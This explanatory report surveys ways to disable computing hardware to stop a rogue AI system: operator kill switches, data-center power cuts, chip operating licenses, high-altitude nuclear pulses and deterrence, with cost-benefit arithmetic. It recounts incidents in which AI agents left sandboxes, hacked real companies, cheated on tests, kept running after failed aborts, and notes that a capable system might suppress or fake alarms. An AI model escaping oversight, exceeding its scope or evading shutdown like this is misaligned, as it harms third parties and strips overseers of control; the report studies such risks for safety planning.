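# Disabling computing hardware to stop a rogue system: methods, limits, law and deterrence

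## What it means to disable a rogue system's hardware

Disabling computing hardware means making computers unable to run or communicate, either temporarily or permanently. Methods range from a typed command to a nuclear explosion at the edge of space. Operators routinely disable hardware for maintenance. As AI systems have begun to act on their own for hours or days at a time, researchers and lawmakers have started asking whether disabling hardware could also stop a rogue system. A rogue system is a computer system, in this report usually an AI system, that acts outside its operators' control and against their intentions.

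### Rogue systems and loss of control

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organization RAND, defines a rogue AI as the system responsible for a loss of control, which occurs when AI systems operate outside human control and in ways that neither developers nor users intended. This definition does not require malice or a plan, so a system that pursues its assigned task past every limit its operators set would qualify.

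Misuse and ordinary failure are different problems from a system going rogue. A criminal who directs an AI agent to break into a bank still controls the agent, and the police can look for the criminal. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice does harm, but its operator can correct it or switch it off. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as Inside Privacy summarizes it, makes roughly these distinctions, though it classes both unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions, separate from misuse.

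Definitions of loss of control differ on whether it can be reversed. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared a range of definitions and found that several, including the one in the previous year's International AI Safety Report, require that no clear path to regaining control exist, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* puts the threshold where the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. If loss of control is irreversible by definition, no shutdown can reverse it. A broader definition is more useful, under which control is lost whenever human oversight no longer constrains an autonomous AI system, even temporarily.

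Stix and colleagues also sort cases by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt. "Deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. Drastic ways of disabling hardware matter mainly in the bounded cases, since an ordinary off switch should deal with a deviation and no measure can help after extinction. The cause matters less, because people can cut a system's power without knowing why it went wrong. Stix and colleagues expect that a loss of control could start either with misalignment, where a system's behavior departs from what its makers wanted, or with pure malfunction.

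### What a running system depends on

A trained AI model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. Running it requires accelerator chips with enough memory for the weights, electricity, cooling, and a network link if the system is to affect anything outside the building. A data center supplies all of this in one place, usually with batteries and generators in case grid power fails.

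Chips stop at once when they lose power. Without cooling, they slow down and then shut off to prevent damage. Without a network, they keep computing but can't send the results to anyone. The weights are harder to deal with, because a copy on an unplugged disk needs none of these and can be used to restart the system later somewhere else.

Running a model also takes far less hardware than training one. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with N weights on D tokens (fragments of words) takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, and producing one token afterwards takes about 2 × N. Training therefore takes about as much computing as generating 3 × D tokens, or 45 trillion tokens for a model trained on 15 trillion. To finish training within months, developers spread it over thousands of tightly linked chips. A single running copy needs only enough chips to hold the weights and respond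 at a useful speed.

Meta's Llama 3.1 gives a sense of scale. In 2024 Meta trained the largest version, with 405 billion weights, on up to 16,000 accelerator chips. Stored at one byte per weight, the model takes up about 405 gigabytes, and one server with eight of the same chips has 640 gigabytes of memory. That is a two-thousandfold difference in chips. Destroying a training cluster would prevent the next model and leave existing copies untouched, and a search for those copies would have to cover any server room with a handful of suitable chips. (A fugitive copy on one server would still be much weaker than thousands of copies in a large data center, so disabling the biggest sites could limit a rogue system without ending it.)

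### Sorting the methods

Two properties matter most when comparing methods: whether anyone can undo the effect, and how much ground it covers.

| | One site | Wide area |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Operator shutdown; power cut | Network cut |
| Permanent | Microwave weapon; physical strike | Remote firmware damage; high-altitude electromagnetic pulse |

In an operator shutdown, the company running the system stops its programs with ordinary commands. A power cut removes the electricity, including the backup supply. A network cut can be as small as one unplugged cable, but it is in the wide-area column because its largest form, an internet shutdown, could hamper machines that nobody has located. Remote firmware damage uses a network to corrupt the low-level software that starts a chip or circuit board, so the machine cannot start until a technician repairs or replaces it.

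The remaining methods use force. A high-power microwave weapon is a non-nuclear device that beams microwave energy at electronics over a limited range. A physical strike is an attack by bomb, missile or sabotage. An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) is a short burst of electromagnetic energy that induces damaging voltages in wires and circuits. A high-altitude EMP (HEMP) comes from a nuclear explosion tens to hundreds of kilometers above the ground.

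The table's cells are rough, since authorities could black out a region as well as a building, and a pulse that destroys one device may only force another to restart. But the columns reflect a real choice. Vermeer left strikes and microwave weapons out of his analysis because they would be hard to scale globally, and he judged that options less harmful than a HEMP would probably be better when people can identify specific targets. The case for wide-area methods therefore depends heavily on not knowing where the copies are.

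Containment stops a rogue system from spreading or coordinating, while eradication removes every running copy. Cutting the network only contains the system, as Vermeer notes for each form of internet shutdown he considers. He adds that people would then have to organize the eradication without the internet. Cutting power at one site stops the copies running there, but they can restart when the power returns unless someone has first dealt with the stored weights.

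### The incidents of 2026

Until recently, the evidence on this came mostly from scenarios. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model involved was an internal research model, never intended for release, which was being tested on its ability to exploit security flaws. Many copies ran as agents, taking actions without a person directing each step. They had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products and ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have had no open internet access.

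The trouble had started two months earlier, on May 12, when an agent in training left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages. By May 26 agents had reached the internet through the same server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call traced the activity to the security test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Heavy agent traffic brought the server down on July 4. Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on July 7. A day later agents were back on the internet with a new message board.

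Between July 11 and 13, the agents executed code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Much of this was an attempt to cheat by finding solutions to their test. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions over roughly two and a half days inside its systems.

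Hugging Face and OpenAI acted separately to stop the agents. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack on its side without knowing who was behind it. This protected Hugging Face, but the agents kept running and turned back to OpenAI's own network. On July 19, the day they gained administrator access to a research cluster, an alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the test runs. Over the next day, responders shut down six workloads that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts, disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages, and blocked outbound network access.

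Those steps contained the system, but eradicating it took longer. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using that family of models and locked the weights, and on July 29 they found and shut down one more version, which had been running with little traffic. The first shutdowns came eleven days after the renewed internet access, and finding the last running version took ten more. This search was on OpenAI's own machines and, as far as the company's account goes, nobody obstructed it. A search across strangers' computers would presumably go worse. On July 19, agents based on a different internal model had also regained administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left behind. Switching off the original copies would not have removed that material.

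OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". It now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and it is working toward fully automatic shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress on July 23, would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government order, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

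The disclosure also prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described three intrusions into real organizations. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, from January, among runs that its first search had missed. It disclosed the fourth in September. In all four, the instructions told a Claude model that it was in an exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

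What ended them, by Anthropic's September account, was mostly luck:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted an account. Four runs attacked this company. The one that Anthropic studied most closely stopped when the company's server ceased responding.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The session itself ran until it timed out, with another malicious package in preparation.
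- An internal research model broke into one company's systems, recognized that the company was real, and stood down. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5 percent of the replays.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the abort command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times, broke into a third party's machine along the way, and stopped when it had used up its allowance of text.

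No one intervened because neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about the open connection. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, months after the earliest intrusions. That month it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. By September it had revised that view and attributed them partly to recklessness and to a biased reading of the evidence that the targets were real. It found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task, which would put these cases near the mild end of the scale that Stix and colleagues propose.

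In one of Anthropic's follow-up experiments, researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run and inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40 percent when the reminder came three steps earlier. This suggests that instructing a system to stop is less reliable than disabling its hardware.

### Four views and six questions

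Some people want a kill switch, meaning any arrangement in software, chips, buildings or networks prepared in advance to stop a system quickly. Others would keep wide-area destruction, including by high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), as a last resort against a system that threatens human survival. Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) want states to expect that rivals will sabotage any bid for AI dominance, so that the threat deters them from trying. Skeptics would rely on none of these measures and would instead try to prevent a rogue system from arising.

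Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone could find the machines and unplug them in time. If not, it matters whether a government or a company could cut machines off or disable them over the network. The case for an electromagnetic pulse as a last resort depends on what it would do to servers inside a building. Whichever view one takes, it also matters who else would lose power, communications or medical care. The measure may be illegal at home or across a border. A threat to disable hardware keeps the peace only if the states it targets believe it and change course.

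## The view that shutdown should be built in beforehand

People who hold this view argue that little can be built during an emergency. If a rogue system can move between servers within hours, operators have no time to write a shutdown procedure, decide who may use it, or add a circuit to a chip made two years earlier. They will have to stop the system with tools that engineers installed and procedures that staff practiced beforehand. Good preparation also limits the harm to others, because an operator who can stop one model or one row of servers has no reason to cut power to a city.

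Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, argue for preparing early. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organization that studies extinction risk from advanced AI. They want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, and they argue that the necessary technology must exist before anyone needs it. Tracking chips, for instance, gets harder the longer governments wait. An appendix lists four kinds of measure for an emergency shutdown:

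- Authorities find the hardware that the rogue system is running on, for example by tracing its internet address.
- Companies and governments slow its spread. Cloud providers, banks and online job platforms check that their customers are real people, security teams fix weaknesses in advance, and publicity campaigns urge people not to cooperate with the system.
- Authorities shut down the machines. Barnett and colleagues consider this fairly straightforward if the system is only in data centers. If it has spread to personal computers, they are unsure that anything would work, and they suggest research on partial grid shutdowns, EMP weapons and pervasive cyberweapons.
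- Stock markets, power grids and supply chains get circuit breakers of their own, so that a failure caused by AI does not cascade.

The first two measures matter because they could keep a system somewhere the easy version of the third still works. The list includes the drastic options only as research ideas, in case that fails.

Other industries already build in automatic stops. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, points to US stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall fast enough, and to nuclear reactors, which have a rapid shutdown system known as SCRAM. People choose the trigger before a crisis, and the system then acts without waiting for further approval. Gruetzemacher argues that developers and governments could install similar circuit breakers for AI now, with little political difficulty. The breakers should fail safe, so that disabling one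 disconnects the AI system.

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers mainly for accidental loss of control, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow. An adversarial system would adapt to a fixed trigger, so against such a system Gruetzemacher prefers escalating measures that officials authorize step by step. This limits the case for building in shutdown beforehand, and the usual response is to add stops in buildings and chips, which a system can't rewrite as easily as software.

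### Stopping the model and its credentials

The quickest way to stop a rogue system is through software. The operator ends the programs that run the model and revokes its credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let it use other computers). This can take seconds, and it harms only the people who were relying on that model.

Companies can already build in a way to shut down AI agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product sold by Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft. It lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company's account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. OpenAI is working toward automatic shutdown for severe cases, as the previous section described. Anthropic has put more effort into testing whether AI monitors notice sabotage.

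An automatic shutdown switch depends on something detecting the problem and triggering it, and detection is the weak part. Axios reports that in Anthropic's tests, the monitors missed 20 of 40 specially designed simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

A software stop also has to run on accounts and machines that the model can't reach. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a cluster in July, and a system with that access could in principle interfere with stop commands sent through the cluster. Revoking credentials works only if the operator finds all of them, including any key material that earlier agents left behind.

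Operators also need to test the stop. A rehearsal would probably have exposed the broken abort command in one of Anthropic's incidents.

### Disconnecting the building

If software fails, staff can disconnect the network or the power. Large data centers generally have emergency power-off controls and manual breakers, but engineers designed them for fires and electrical accidents. They cut off everything on the circuit, which might include a hospital's records as well as a rogue model. To make a shutdown more precise, the operator has to plan ahead by putting high-risk AI work on its own circuits and network links, finding out which other services share them, and making sure the shutdown covers the batteries and generators that would otherwise take over.

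The operator also needs to control the restart, since a stopped system can start running again when power is restored. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centers in a "safe mode" for diagnosis.

To resist tampering, the final control should be manual and have no network connection. In 2017, attackers planted malware, later named Triton, in the networked safety shutdown system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. No one can hack a manual breaker remotely, although someone might persuade its operator not to use it.

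The case for drills is that a person must decide whether to act on an alarm. OpenAI's monitor worked in June, but the on-call staff advised against acting on its alarm, and better switches would not have helped. A useful drill would rehearse that decision, including who may order a stop, how much evidence they need, and whom they must call. It would then disconnect a working cluster to measure how long that takes and see what else fails.

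None of this requires a new invention. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about checking whether countries keep an agreement on AI. Most of the technical methods it examines need years of research first, but physical access to data centers can often substitute for them. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras right away. A government that wanted a working shutdown within months would probably do better to start with physical measures at data centers than with changes to chips.

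### Operating licenses for chips

Building-level controls depend on the owner's cooperation, which a smuggler with stolen chips would not give. Some researchers therefore want a shutdown mechanism inside the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes "operating licenses" that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Without a current license, the chip would not run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the licenses to temporary passwords, each good for a set amount of computing, after which the chip shuts down or slows.

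Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed hardware design. Manufacturers would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Every block would control some minor operation that the chip can't do without, such as passing data in the right direction. One license cycle would go as follows:

1. The chip powers on with an allowance of zero, so the blocks hold back their operations.
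2. Each block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
3. The chip's owner sends the nonces to an authorizer, such as a regulator. The chip needs no live connection for this, and in an emergency a courier could carry them on a storage device.
4. If the authorizer approves, it signs each nonce with a secret private key. The signed message is the license.
5. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuits. A license for a different nonce fails the check, so the owner can't reuse an old one.
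6. A valid license raises the allowance by a fixed amount, and each operation then lowers it by one.
7. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its operation, and the chip can't compute properly until a new license arrives.

The authorizer shuts a chip down by no longer signing licenses for it. Engineers call this a dead man's switch. Petrie chose it because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are offline, shielded and in an unknown place. Withholding licenses can therefore stop machines that nobody has located, unlike cutting their power or bombing them.

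The size of the license determines how long a stolen cluster can keep running. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives a sample license for 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at one billion cycles per second would use up that license in about 11.6 days, and one running at two billion would use it up in about 5.8 days.

Suppose intruders take over a cluster through the network and keep it running. Each license lasts L days at full speed, and the authorizer needs D days to notice the theft. In the worst case, the chips renew their licenses just before the authorizer starts refusing, so the intruders get D + L days. If the authorizer takes three days to notice, the intruders get ten days with weekly licenses and four with daily ones.

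Stockpiling licenses makes this much worse. If the 2024 design let each chip store S unused licenses, the limit would become D + (1 + S) × L. Four spare weekly licenses would stretch the ten days to 38. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licenses before issuing it more.

These figures assume chips running at full speed. The allowance measures computing rather than calendar time, so intruders could make it last longer by working more slowly. Thieves who physically carry the chips away would do worse, because the allowance returns to zero when the power goes off. (In the 2024 design, any stored licenses would survive the move.)

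Even daily licenses are slow compared with the Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents gained administrator access in well under a day. A license is better understood as a backstop for when the faster methods fail or the owner won't use them.

Licensing also provides no way to distinguish a rogue model from any other program. Until someone identifies the chips a rogue model is using, the authorizer has to keep licensing all chips or refuse all of them, and a general refusal would shut down chips the model isn't using.

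### How secure and how ready the chips are

The 2025 design resists tampering by using thousands of blocks on each chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would take up roughly 0.5 percent of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without breaking the chip around them. The main design stores only the public key on the chip, so there is no secret for an attacker to extract.

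Anyone who steals the authorizer's private key can license any chip that relies on it, and anyone who destroys every copy can disable those chips permanently. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign together, giving different batches of chips different keys, and keeping backups in several places.

The design's main security goal is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. That goal fits threats such as a stolen training cluster or a rogue system trying to grow very large. The design offers less protection against a single escaped copy, which might need only eight chips, and an attacker with good laboratory equipment might unlock that many.

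Chip licensing is still a proposal. CNAS found in 2024 that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features, including ways to ensure that only approved software runs. But manufacturers had not generally designed those features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate protection. Barnett and colleagues were more pessimistic a year later. They gave hardware-enabled controls their lowest readiness grade, meaning that not even a functional prototype exists, and graded data-center controls higher.

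The 2024 design, meant as a shortcut, would put the license check in firmware. Petrie thought manufacturers could deliver it as an update within a year, even to chips they had already sold. Owners would have to install the update, and the check would be easier to defeat by physical tampering. Without such an update, a hardware mandate would cover only new chips, and existing ones could still run anything.

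That delay is the best argument for starting early. CNAS points out that governments could require the feature in chips now and decide later what would justify refusing a license.

### The dispute over chip kill switches

Nvidia, whose chips would be most affected, makes the main objection. In August 2025 it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which states that its chips do not and should not have kill switches. The same family of chips runs CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. A built-in way to disable them would be a single point of failure and, in Nvidia's words, "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

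Nvidia compares a hardwired shutdown switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to read the messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government eventually abandoned it. Nvidia does not object to optional software that the owner controls, but it likens a hardwired switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. The company has a commercial interest in selling chips that no outsider can turn off, but its security argument still deserves an answer.

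Operating licenses avoid part of this problem. Their designs are public, so they are not secret back doors, and a hacker has no "off" command to send. But because the switch is designed to fail safe, an attacker who knocked out the licensing service would stop every chip that depended on it once the allowances ran out. Petrie proposes issuing licenses that last for days and preparing other ways to deliver them. Longer licenses would give the authorizer more time to repair the service, but they would also let a stolen cluster run for longer. Nvidia is therefore right that licensing would create a new vulnerability, and a government might also misuse the switch for political ends. Whether to accept the vulnerability depends on how likely one thinks it is that gentler measures will fail to stop a rogue system.

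Supporters of chip security legislation mostly reply instead that their bill does not involve kill switches. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* explains that software could locate a chip to within about 50 miles by timing a signal's journey to it. The software could not slow the chip or turn it off. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated the technique on H100 chips.

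The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the law as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, such as a kill switch. A manufacturer could still choose to add one.

Opponents also object to location tracking. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that tracking features would give attackers a way in. Other critics, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), worry that tracking could lead to more intrusive controls later. They had some reason to worry, because the bill's original text, which the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga published in May 2025, ordered a study, within a year, of what further mechanisms the government should add to chips.

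The bill has since come close to passing. A House committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). By November 11 it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported. On December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final version. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that it went in with minimal changes. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for half a century. (The AI Kill Switch Act is a separate proposal.)

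In the week of that decision, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its chip-tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Tracking would help with finding the hardware, the first item on MIRI's emergency list, but someone would still have to go to the building and turn it off.

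## The view that wide-area destruction should be kept as a last resort

Built-in shutdown works only on machines that someone prepared in advance. It could not stop a rogue system that had copied itself onto older chips, company servers and home computers in many countries, and nobody would have a complete list of those machines. Some people therefore want governments to keep the option of destroying electronics across whole regions, including machines that nobody has found. The method usually proposed is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP).

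One argument for keeping wide-area destruction available as a last resort is that its harm would be less final than extinction. Losing working electronics across a continent would kill an enormous number of people, but survivors could rebuild. Another argument is that a single nuclear-armed state could detonate warheads in space at short notice, whereas most other worldwide measures need the cooperation of many governments and companies. Vermeer gives this as the main reason to consider HEMP at all.

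Few people defend the view outright, and most writers who raise the idea ask whether it would work. *AI Takeover Failsafes*, an undated comparison on a personal website, comes close to defending it. It lists pulse weapons last among 16 measures and estimates that using them would kill millions, but suggests that nothing else may be fast enough against a rapid takeover.

### From burning chips to nuclear pulses

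The idea has roots in a thought experiment about preventing dangerous AI from being built. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argued that whoever first controls a sufficiently powerful AI must use it for a "pivotal act", a single large intervention that stops everyone else from building an AI that kills us all. Yudkowsky's example was to "burn all GPUs", the processors that run most AI, by having nanomachines find and destroy them. Yudkowsky did not advocate doing this, and used the example only to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take.

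In the discussion of the essay, a reader asked whether a few high-altitude nuclear explosions could achieve much the same thing. The question bore on a central claim in Yudkowsky's argument, that people could not solve the problem with the means they already had. Nuclear weapons already exist, so if a pulse could destroy the world's GPUs, that claim would be hard to defend.

One reply was that electronics without long wires would almost certainly survive, although the pulse might disable the power and network links they depend on. Other readers pointed out that factories could make more GPUs, and that violence on this scale would unite people against whoever committed it. At best, the pulse would delay AI development once. A delay could be more useful against a system already running, because people might use the time to find and erase the remaining copies.

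The same month, Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, imagined a worldwide network of non-nuclear pulse emitters that would shut down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI agents. Critch left open whether this would be enough, but argued that several states and companies should build the network piece by piece, because one laboratory planning to burn everyone's GPUs would frighten its rivals into racing ahead. Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused.

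Vermeer's RAND paper of November 2025 examines a nuclear high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) alongside a global internet shutdown and AI tools built to fight other AI. It does not recommend using HEMP. Vermeer writes that HEMP could serve as an "absolute last resort" if other measures had failed, but concludes that it may not be viable at all. In an interview for Keating's *How to kill a rogue AI* (Vox, 2026), he complained that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work.

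Clark (2025), in issue 436 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, reads Vermeer's paper as showing that HEMP would do too much harm to be used, since the collapse of health and food systems would cause mass death. Vermeer's wording leaves open the use of HEMP, but only if four conditions hold.

### Vermeer's four conditions

The electromagnetic pulse must damage or disrupt the hardware. Otherwise a state would wreck its own power grid, and the servers might only need restarting. Vermeer thinks nobody can be sure the pulse would affect the hardware without setting off a real weapon, and he notes that the buildings around large computing facilities may weaken it considerably. Damage to power lines could still deprive the AI of electricity.

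*voyantvoid's Shortform* raises the idea of attaching long cables to GPUs to make them more vulnerable, as a cheaper alternative to off-switches inside chips. Longer wires do pick up more energy, but an owner could presumably remove the cable, and someone would have to find the chips already in use to add one.

**The state must have enough suitable warheads and missiles.** Each explosion produces a strong field over a fairly small area, so a global attack could take more than a hundred explosions, spaced out in time. Copies of the system outside those areas could keep running, and the gaps between explosions might give it time to respond. Keating points out that all these plans also assume people still command their governments and armed forces.

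An electromagnetic pulse would help only if it damaged the AI more than it damaged humanity's ability to fight back. People would need computers, communications and electricity to deal with whatever survived. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, the pulse might weaken people more than the AI.

This condition is a problem for the last-resort argument, because a pulse may work best against systems that don't justify using it. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would likely doom itself too. An AI that still needs people to run power stations and replace broken parts is vulnerable to a pulse, but it also has a reason to keep people alive. An AI that can manage without people is a more plausible extinction threat, and Vermeer assumes that the worst cases involve one. Such an AI is also the most likely to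 have protected its hardware and power supply.

**Other nuclear states must not retaliate.** A HEMP attack over foreign territory would look like the start of a nuclear war, and a government with minutes to decide might retaliate. Vermeer thinks that avoiding this would take communication among several countries and a credible signal of intent. But a state that must first persuade its rivals loses much of HEMP's main advantage, which is that one state can use it quickly and alone. It may also have to persuade them over networks that the rogue system has already entered.

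Vermeer judges it extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, especially if the attack had to be global.

### Why a known location removes the case for a pulse

A pulse's main advantage is that it can hit machines nobody has located. For known targets, Vermeer suggests instead cutting power to a group of data centers or even a whole region.

The limited supply of warheads also supports this view. Vermeer assumes that a state could find enough warheads for a limited set of known targets, such as all of one country's data centers. Warheads would run short if the targets were unknown and the attack had to cover much of the Earth. A pulse is therefore most practical when other measures would be enough.

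A known site in an uncooperative country is harder to shut down, since nobody there may be willing to cut the power. Even then, a conventional strike on the building would do far less damage than an electromagnetic pulse over the surrounding region. In 2023, Yudkowsky publicly called for governments to be willing to bomb an unauthorized data center, which is a target at a known location.

### A worked example

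Whether a pulse could ever be the lesser harm depends on a few quantities, which anyone can vary. The figures below are invented for illustration. Let

- *p* be the probability that the rogue system will kill everyone if nobody uses the pulse;
- *e* be the probability that the pulse prevents this, if it would otherwise happen;
- *L* be the loss from extinction, here 8 billion deaths;
- *D* be the damage the pulse is certain to do, here 800 million deaths from the loss of power, food and medical care.

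The pulse saves *p × e × L* lives on average and costs *D*. It is the lesser harm only if

*p × e × L > D*, or *p × e > D / L*.

With these figures, *p × e* must exceed 10 percent. If the pulse has an even chance of working, extinction must be more than 20 percent likely. Both thresholds are slightly too strict, because they count some people twice if the pulse fails and everyone dies anyway.

The risk of nuclear retaliation raises the threshold for *p × e*. If there is a 20 percent chance that another state retaliates and kills 2 billion more people, expected deaths rise by 400 million and *p × e* must exceed 15 percent.

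| Chance that the pulse works (*e*) | Required probability of extinction (*p*) | Required *p* with the risk of retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% | about 19% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 20% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | no probability is enough | no probability is enough |

Vermeer's first three conditions all affect *e*. If each had an even chance of holding, independently of the others, *e* would be at most 12.5 percent. Extinction would then have to be more than 80 percent likely to justify wide-area destruction, and if the risk of retaliation were included, no probability of extinction would be high enough.

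The table also makes the pulse look better than it should by comparing it with doing nothing. Suppose regional power cuts would kill 50 million people and have a 30 percent chance of preventing extinction. A pulse with a 50 percent chance would add only 20 percentage points and kill 750 million more people. Even without retaliation, extinction would have to be about 47 percent likely before the pulse was the better choice.

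Someone who gives great weight to future generations will object that 8 billion deaths far understates the loss from extinction. In *Existential Risk*, Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. He proposes the maxipok rule, which is to maximize the probability of avoiding any such catastrophe. Yudkowsky reasons similarly, and would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people.

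If *L* is made a thousand times larger to count people not yet born, a pulse with an even chance of working becomes worthwhile once the chance of extinction reaches 0.02 percent. But the same weight then applies to any chance that the pulse itself ends civilization for good, for example by starting a nuclear war. If that chance is 1 percent, the threshold rises to about 2 percent. The 800 million deaths now hardly affect the result, which depends almost entirely on two small probabilities that nobody knows how to measure.

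### How a false alarm changes the answer

The example so far has taken *p* as given, but in a crisis officials would have to estimate it from incomplete reports. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants acted as senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Real officials would also have to decide whether the attack came from a rogue AI and whether it threatened human survival.

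Suppose that one in every 1,000 crises serious enough for officials to consider wide-area destruction involves a system that would kill everyone. Suppose also that officials have a test that flags 99 percent of these real cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Among 100,000 such crises, the test would flag 99 of the 100 real cases and 999 of the other 99,900, so only about 9 percent of flagged crises would be real.

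That is well below the 20 percent threshold. With an even chance of working, a pulse would save about 360 million lives on average and kill 800 million people. If a second, equally accurate test also indicated a crisis, the probability that the crisis was real would rise to about 91 percent, and the pulse would be worth using on these figures.

The second test helps this much only if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Two agencies reading the same corrupted logs would in effect be running one test. Commenters on Critch's proposal worried that any monitor complex enough to recognize rogue AI would also be hackable, so a capable system could suppress the alarm. A hostile government or the system itself might also fake an alarm to trick a state into crippling its own infrastructure.

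False alarms are also a problem for anyone who accepts the 2 percent threshold. A state that fired whenever extinction seemed 2 percent likely would be wrong 49 times out of 50, and its first mistake might leave it without enough infrastructure to fire again.

Many more errors are acceptable when a measure is reversible. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity is workable because a mistaken pause does little harm. According to Axios, the company believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Before using an electromagnetic pulse, officials would need strong evidence that the alarm was true, and a real rogue system could spread further while they gathered it.

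## The view that threatening to disable hardware keeps the peace

A prepared shutdown and a last-resort pulse are responses to a system that is already loose. Supporters of deterrence want to act earlier, by making governments expect rivals to wreck the most dangerous AI projects before they are finished. If the threat works, nobody has to carry it out, and the system that might have escaped is never built.

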